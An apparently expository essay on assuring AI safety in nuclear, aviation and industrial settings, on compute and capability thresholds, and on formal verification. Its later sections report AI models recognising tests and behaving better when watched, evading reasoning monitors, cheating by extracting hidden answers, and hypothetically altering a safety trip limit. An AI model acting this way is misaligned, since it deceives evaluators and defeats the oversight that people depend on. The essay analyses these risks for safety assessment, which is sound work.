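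Regulators and companies from several countries also worked through a mock safety case for AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* concludes that an explainable model is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that plants still need several layers of defence. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physics models. When they considered using such AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, they insisted on diverse and redundant barriers.

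No regulator has publicly reported accepting a trained AI model in a function that shuts down a power reactor. Safety categories make this difficult. IEC nuclear standards put the most important functions, including reactor trips, in category A, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* interprets IEC 60880, the software standard for that category, as ruling AI out. US rules distinguish safety-related equipment from other equipment, and require a reactor's protection system to keep working if any single part of the control system fails. An AI controller would therefore need an independent shutdown system, as in the pressure vessel example.

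AI is already common in less critical nuclear work. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to integrate AI into their operations this year, and most did. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes a new assistant that helps staff search huge collections of plant documents. A wrong answer from it can't move a control rod, but it could mislead an engineer who doesn't check the original document.

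A shutdown system gains little from AI when the danger is a temperature or pressure above a known limit. A neural network could be more useful for recognising unusual combinations of readings before any single reading reaches its limit. Engineers could let the network trigger a shutdown but never block one, so its failures couldn't disable the existing protection. False alarms would then be the main problem. A network that checks the plant every second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks would shut the reactor down about 32 times a year.

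## General-purpose AI: rules that start from capability

The standards for aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial plants require someone to state what a system is for. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell general-purpose models without specifying one purpose, and customers use the same model to write letters, search for security flaws and operate other software. Lawmakers and the companies themselves have instead written rules for these models that add duties once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is either a level of ability or an amount of training computation used as a stand-in for it.

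### Two schemes in one European law

The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. One part applies to high-risk uses. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists examples including safety components in transport, AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the details to those industries' rules, which is why EASA is writing them into aviation law.

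The Act treats high-risk systems as a single class, so a program that screens job applicants and one that guides a scalpel have the same list of duties. It sets no maximum failure rate for either. Any difference in how much proof they require has to come from product law and technical standards.

The other part of the Act covers general-purpose models. Their providers must document each model and give information to companies that build on it. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model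 is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users.

Engineers usually estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the line. With 120 billion parameters it would be over.

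The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission can therefore enforce the duties that depend on capability before most of those that depend on use have begun.

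### American laws and company frameworks

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of complying, though revenue doesn't measure a model's capability or the harm it could cause.

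SB 53 defines the catastrophic risk it is meant to prevent as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from certain causes, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A brake controller that killed a hundred people in separate crashes would not meet this definition.

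The companies' own frameworks measure ability more directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical one could create new ways. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind has similar "critical capability levels". Anthropic has thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and it revised both before publishing its *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

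Reaching a threshold triggers protections, much as a hazard classification triggers an assurance level. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly, encrypting its files, monitoring everything it does, and requiring it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

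These thresholds work only if someone can measure the abilities they refer to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which in one task involved extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated and no longer distinguish between strong models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that such abilities are getting harder to measure. A model can also cross a threshold without anyone noticing. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*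 (2026), the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe but may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why start from capability

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for regulating the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that capabilities spread quickly.

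A functional hazard assessment begins with a list of functions, so it can't handle a general-purpose model. An airplane's maker knows what its altimeter will be used for, but the maker of a general model can't rule out that someone will use it to design a virus. The worst consequence depends on what any user might attempt, and on what the model might do by itself if it has access to other systems. Without a fixed use to limit the damage, the best available limit is what the model is able to do, such as whether it can write a working computer attack.

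A use-based rule can also come too late, because it takes effect when someone proposes a use, and by then the developer may have published the weights for anyone to copy. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favour compute because regulators can measure it cheaply and before training starts. They recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination.

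### Why start from consequence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue the opposite in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. One of their examples is an email that persuades somebody to open an attachment. A marketing department and a criminal might send the same text, and the model has no access to the attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that tests of the model alone can't establish whether it is safe, and that many defences belong elsewhere, such as in software that scans email.

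In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Khlaaf (2023) argues that developers of general models should define operational design domains and analyse hazards within them, as other industries do. She considers the safety of such a model practically impossible to assess without a defined domain. Supporters of capability thresholds start from the same difficulty, but Khlaaf would address it by having developers describe how the model will be used.

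Compute is a poor measure of danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that its relation to risk is uncertain and changes quickly as training methods improve. R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American systems on some tests in early 2025, was built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold.

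The gap is much larger for small networks in dangerous roles. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has about 13,000 parameters. Training it on a billion examples would take about 8 × 10¹³ operations, less than a hundred-billionth of the threshold. Yet a wrong turn could kill everyone on two aircraft. MCAS involved no training at all, so a threshold based on training compute would not cover it.

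The two arguments are compatible. Supporters of compute thresholds don't propose using them to certify collision avoidance, for which the AI Act has its high-risk scheme. But hazard analysis gives little guidance on a model that anyone can download and use for anything. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung connect the two in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), arguing that companies should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable and derive their capability thresholds from that. However, they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the direct basis for most decisions, so companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

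### What capability changes in a hazard analysis

Replacing a weak model with a strong one in the same function doesn't necessarily make a failure more severe. If the model's only output turns a heater up or down, the worst possible failure is a burst vessel, whether the model has 13,000 parameters or a trillion.

The analysis changes if the model can reach other systems. At the chemical plant, the pressure trip may fail once in 2,000 demands. Engineers treat the trip as independent of the AI controller because the two use different sensors and logic, but both are connected to the plant's network. A small neural network trained to control heating couldn't exploit that connection. A general model with Critical cybersecurity abilities might, either at an attacker's direction or because raising the trip limit increases output. If it altered the limit before one demand in 1,000, the trip would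 fail about once in 670 demands, and its performance would drop from SIL 3 to SIL 2. The engineers could prevent this by keeping the trip off the network, but they would first have to recognise that the model could reach it.

Capability can also make a failure less controllable. Suppose a medical model is wrong in one case out of ten and doctors catch nine in ten of its errors, so one case in 100 goes wrong. A better model is wrong in one case out of 1,000. Its errors are rare and persuasive, and the doctors, who have stopped looking for them, catch only one in ten, so about one case in 1,100 goes wrong. Patients are about 11 times safer, but a hazard analysis that kept the old catch rate would put the improvement at 100 times.

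People use a more capable model in more conditions. The owner of a self-driving taxi that runs only on dry days may start sending it out in snow because a new model seems able to cope. Each added condition needs its own evidence, which the old test miles don't provide.

The existing method can account for all these effects. It calls for more evidence if they raise the severity or lower the controllability, but not because of a high capability score alone.

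### Models that recognise a test

A capable model can also weaken the evidence that engineers already rely on. The 3/*p* rule assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as in use, which is a safe assumption for a pressure switch. The assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a general model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

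Evidence that models do so has grown quickly. The AI news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although it writes out less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Apollo therefore concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

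OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that later versions will probably recognise tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. This goes further than OpenAI's findings, though they show a trend in that direction.

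Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and a small experiment suggests that it does for at least one model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that they could complete by cheating. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent of runs to 7 percent. It barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 percent to 53. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, so it may recognise only tests that look like traps.

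The effect on reliability testing is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, and assume that it never fails those. Only the other tests provide any evidence about its behaviour in use. To show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate in use is below *p*, engineers then need about

*n* = 3 / (*p*(1 − *a*))

tests without a failure. For a rate of one in 1,000, an unaware model needs 3,000 tests. If the model recognises 41.1 percent of them, the number rises to about 5,100, which is tolerable. At 99 percent it is 300,000, and at 100 percent no number is enough. The engineers also have to know *a*, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic chose transcripts for its own case studies in which the model had not mentioned a test, and acknowledged that this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

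For a model with a narrow function, engineers have a better remedy, which is to record sensor readings from a working plant and replay them to the model. If the test inputs are identical to those in use, the model cannot distinguish the test from real use. This is much harder to achieve for an assistant that can search the internet, check the date and examine the computer it runs on. The physical monitors used in industry avoid the problem because a pressure trip depends on the pressure, regardless of the model's reasoning.

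### METR's review of a safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is among the most detailed attempts to argue that a general-purpose model is acceptably safe. It covers the models the company had on 15 July 2026, including one it had not released. Its case on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, consists of eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the monitoring and testing used to oversee them. Much of the rest of the case depends on this claim, because if a model couldn't hide serious misbehaviour, the fact that nobody has seen any is good evidence that there isn't much.

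Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

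So the low rating depends mostly on the one thing Anthropic is working to change. A chemical plant would be in a similar position if its vessel were safe because the heater was too weak to burst it. That argument would be sound, but it would no longer hold once the company installed a stronger heater.

| Part of the argument | Evidence for it in July 2026 | What a more capable model does to it |
|---|---|---|
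| Models can't evade oversight well | Tests of how well they hide their behaviour | The ability grows, and a model may conceal it in the tests |
| Severe misalignment is unlikely | No signs of it in tests or in similar earlier models | Clean tests count for less, and earlier models are less similar |
| Monitoring would stop most harm in time | A harmful plan would probably need several attempts | Fewer attempts are needed, and each is harder to spot |

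The last row can decline very fast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan takes ten attempts and a monitor has a one-half chance of catching each. The chance that it misses them all is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. If a stronger model needs only two attempts and the monitor has a one-fifth chance of catching each, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, but the method does not prevent a change this large from one model to the next. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale among the limitations.

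The clean tests lose value in a similar way. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned. If the tests would reveal severe misalignment 95 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent. If they would reveal it only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 5.3 percent, which is nearly ten times as high.

Aviation avoids this by requiring evidence for each version of a system and not counting arguments that no longer apply. Anthropic could do something similar by stating the level of capability at which each claim no longer holds. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, a stronger model, less than four months after the date its report covers.

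The review also falls short of the independence that standards such as IEC 61508 require. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. For the later review of automated research, METR had much more private data and could disclose any redactions. METR also found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

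This is difficult partly because nobody has agreed what an adequate case would contain. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could check. METR had to judge an argument whose form Anthropic had chosen, whereas a certifier of aircraft software can go through 71 objectives.

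### Software proofs written by AI

More capable models can also produce evidence. Formal verification has always been expensive. In the best-known example, researchers spent several years writing about 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. If an AI model can write such proofs, makers could afford the strongest kind of evidence for much more of their software.

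Using language models to write formally verified programs has quickly become realistic. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44 percent in Verus, and 27 percent in Lean, where the person or model writing the proof has to supply more of the steps. On an older Dafny test in which the model only had to complete the proof, the best result rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

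In early 2026, the mathematician Kim Morrison used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. Claude also proved that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the project in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026).

Soon afterwards, the programmer Kiran Gopinathan tested the new library with about 100 million damaged or random inputs. The tests exposed no memory errors in the proved code, a remarkable result for a compression library, but they did expose two bugs in the code around it. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. The other was in a part that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a proof.

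The specification is the larger gap. Suppose engineers specify only that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so a proof checker will accept it. The engineers also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. People often leave out conditions that seem too obvious to write down, and a model that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find the omission before they do. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests suggests this is a practical worry.

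AI has had its most impressive successes with proofs in mathematics, where this gap is small. For example, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what there was to prove, but nobody has an equally short and settled statement of what an airliner's flight controls must do.

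The checker is easier to trust. As with proofs about neural networks, a small program can check the result, so developers don't have to trust or even understand the model that wrote it. They still have to trust the checker and the compiler that turns the proved code into machine code. Since some models can now find unknown flaws in well-protected software, a prudent developer would use two checkers written by different people.

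The developer should also be careful about using one model to write the formal specification, review it and write the tests, because the model may misread a requirement in the same way each time. DO-178C requires a second person for this reason, and a second copy of the same model would hardly qualify.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from software to AI systems acting in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

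- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of breaking it stays below a limit.

For the pressure vessel, the world model would be equations for heat and pressure, with allowances for sensor errors and impurities. The specification could be that the pressure stays below 12 bar, and the proof might show that the controller lets the pressure reach that limit less than once in a billion hours. The closed-loop proofs for collision avoidance are small examples of the same method. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will help write the world models and proofs for much harder problems.

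Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and nobody could measure a particular body precisely enough to use such a model. Dickson also expected advances in AI to come too late to make much difference. AI has since become very good at finding proofs, but that doesn't provide the biological models and measurements such a proof would need.

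Supporters can reply that a world model needn't be exact if its assumptions are cautious. Engineers routinely assume the strongest wind or the fastest reaction and prove that the system copes. This works when they know the worst case, as they usually do for a vessel or an aircraft's turning circle, but it works badly for a system that talks to people, because no one can put a sensible upper limit on how a person may respond to a sentence. The proposal therefore seems most useful for the kinds of functions that safety engineers already handle, and least useful for the open-ended models that prompted it.

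### What a capable model would have to show

Today's rules wouldn't admit a general-purpose model to a DAL A or SIL 4 function at all. The draft aviation standard stops at level C, and ISO/IEC's guidance offers no acceptable way to use AI whose risks no known method can reduce enough. If those limits were lifted, existing practice at the top levels indicates what the maker would have to produce:

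| Evidence | What the maker would have to show | What greater capability contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every way the function can fail, and everything else the model can reach | Ideas for failures that engineers missed, but also new failures to analyse |
| Specification | Precise limits on the output throughout the ODD | A draft, which people still have to judge |
| Failure rate | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, or the SIL 4 limit | Fewer errors, though tests can't demonstrate so low a rate |
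| Proof | That the outputs stay within the limits, with the weights as installed | Proofs about small programs; nobody has such a proof for a large general model |
| Independence | That no single fault disables both the model and its backup | Nothing, and possibly a new way to disable the backup |
| Fixed version | That the model in service is the one tested | Nothing |

Better benchmark scores are not on this list because even a perfect score on a few thousand questions can't support the claim that failures are rare enough. In principle, 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure could support that claim for an emergency function at SIL 4. But the result would be valid only if the model couldn't tell a simulation from a real emergency, an assumption nobody had to defend when testing a pressure switch.

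The maker could more easily keep the model out of the plant and have it write a short program for the trip, along with a proof that the program cuts the heat whenever the pressure reaches the limit. Engineers would review the specification, an independent checker would verify the proof, and testers would run the program on the real hardware. The model's capability would not matter to this assessment, because they would be assessing only a few hundred lines of ordinary code.
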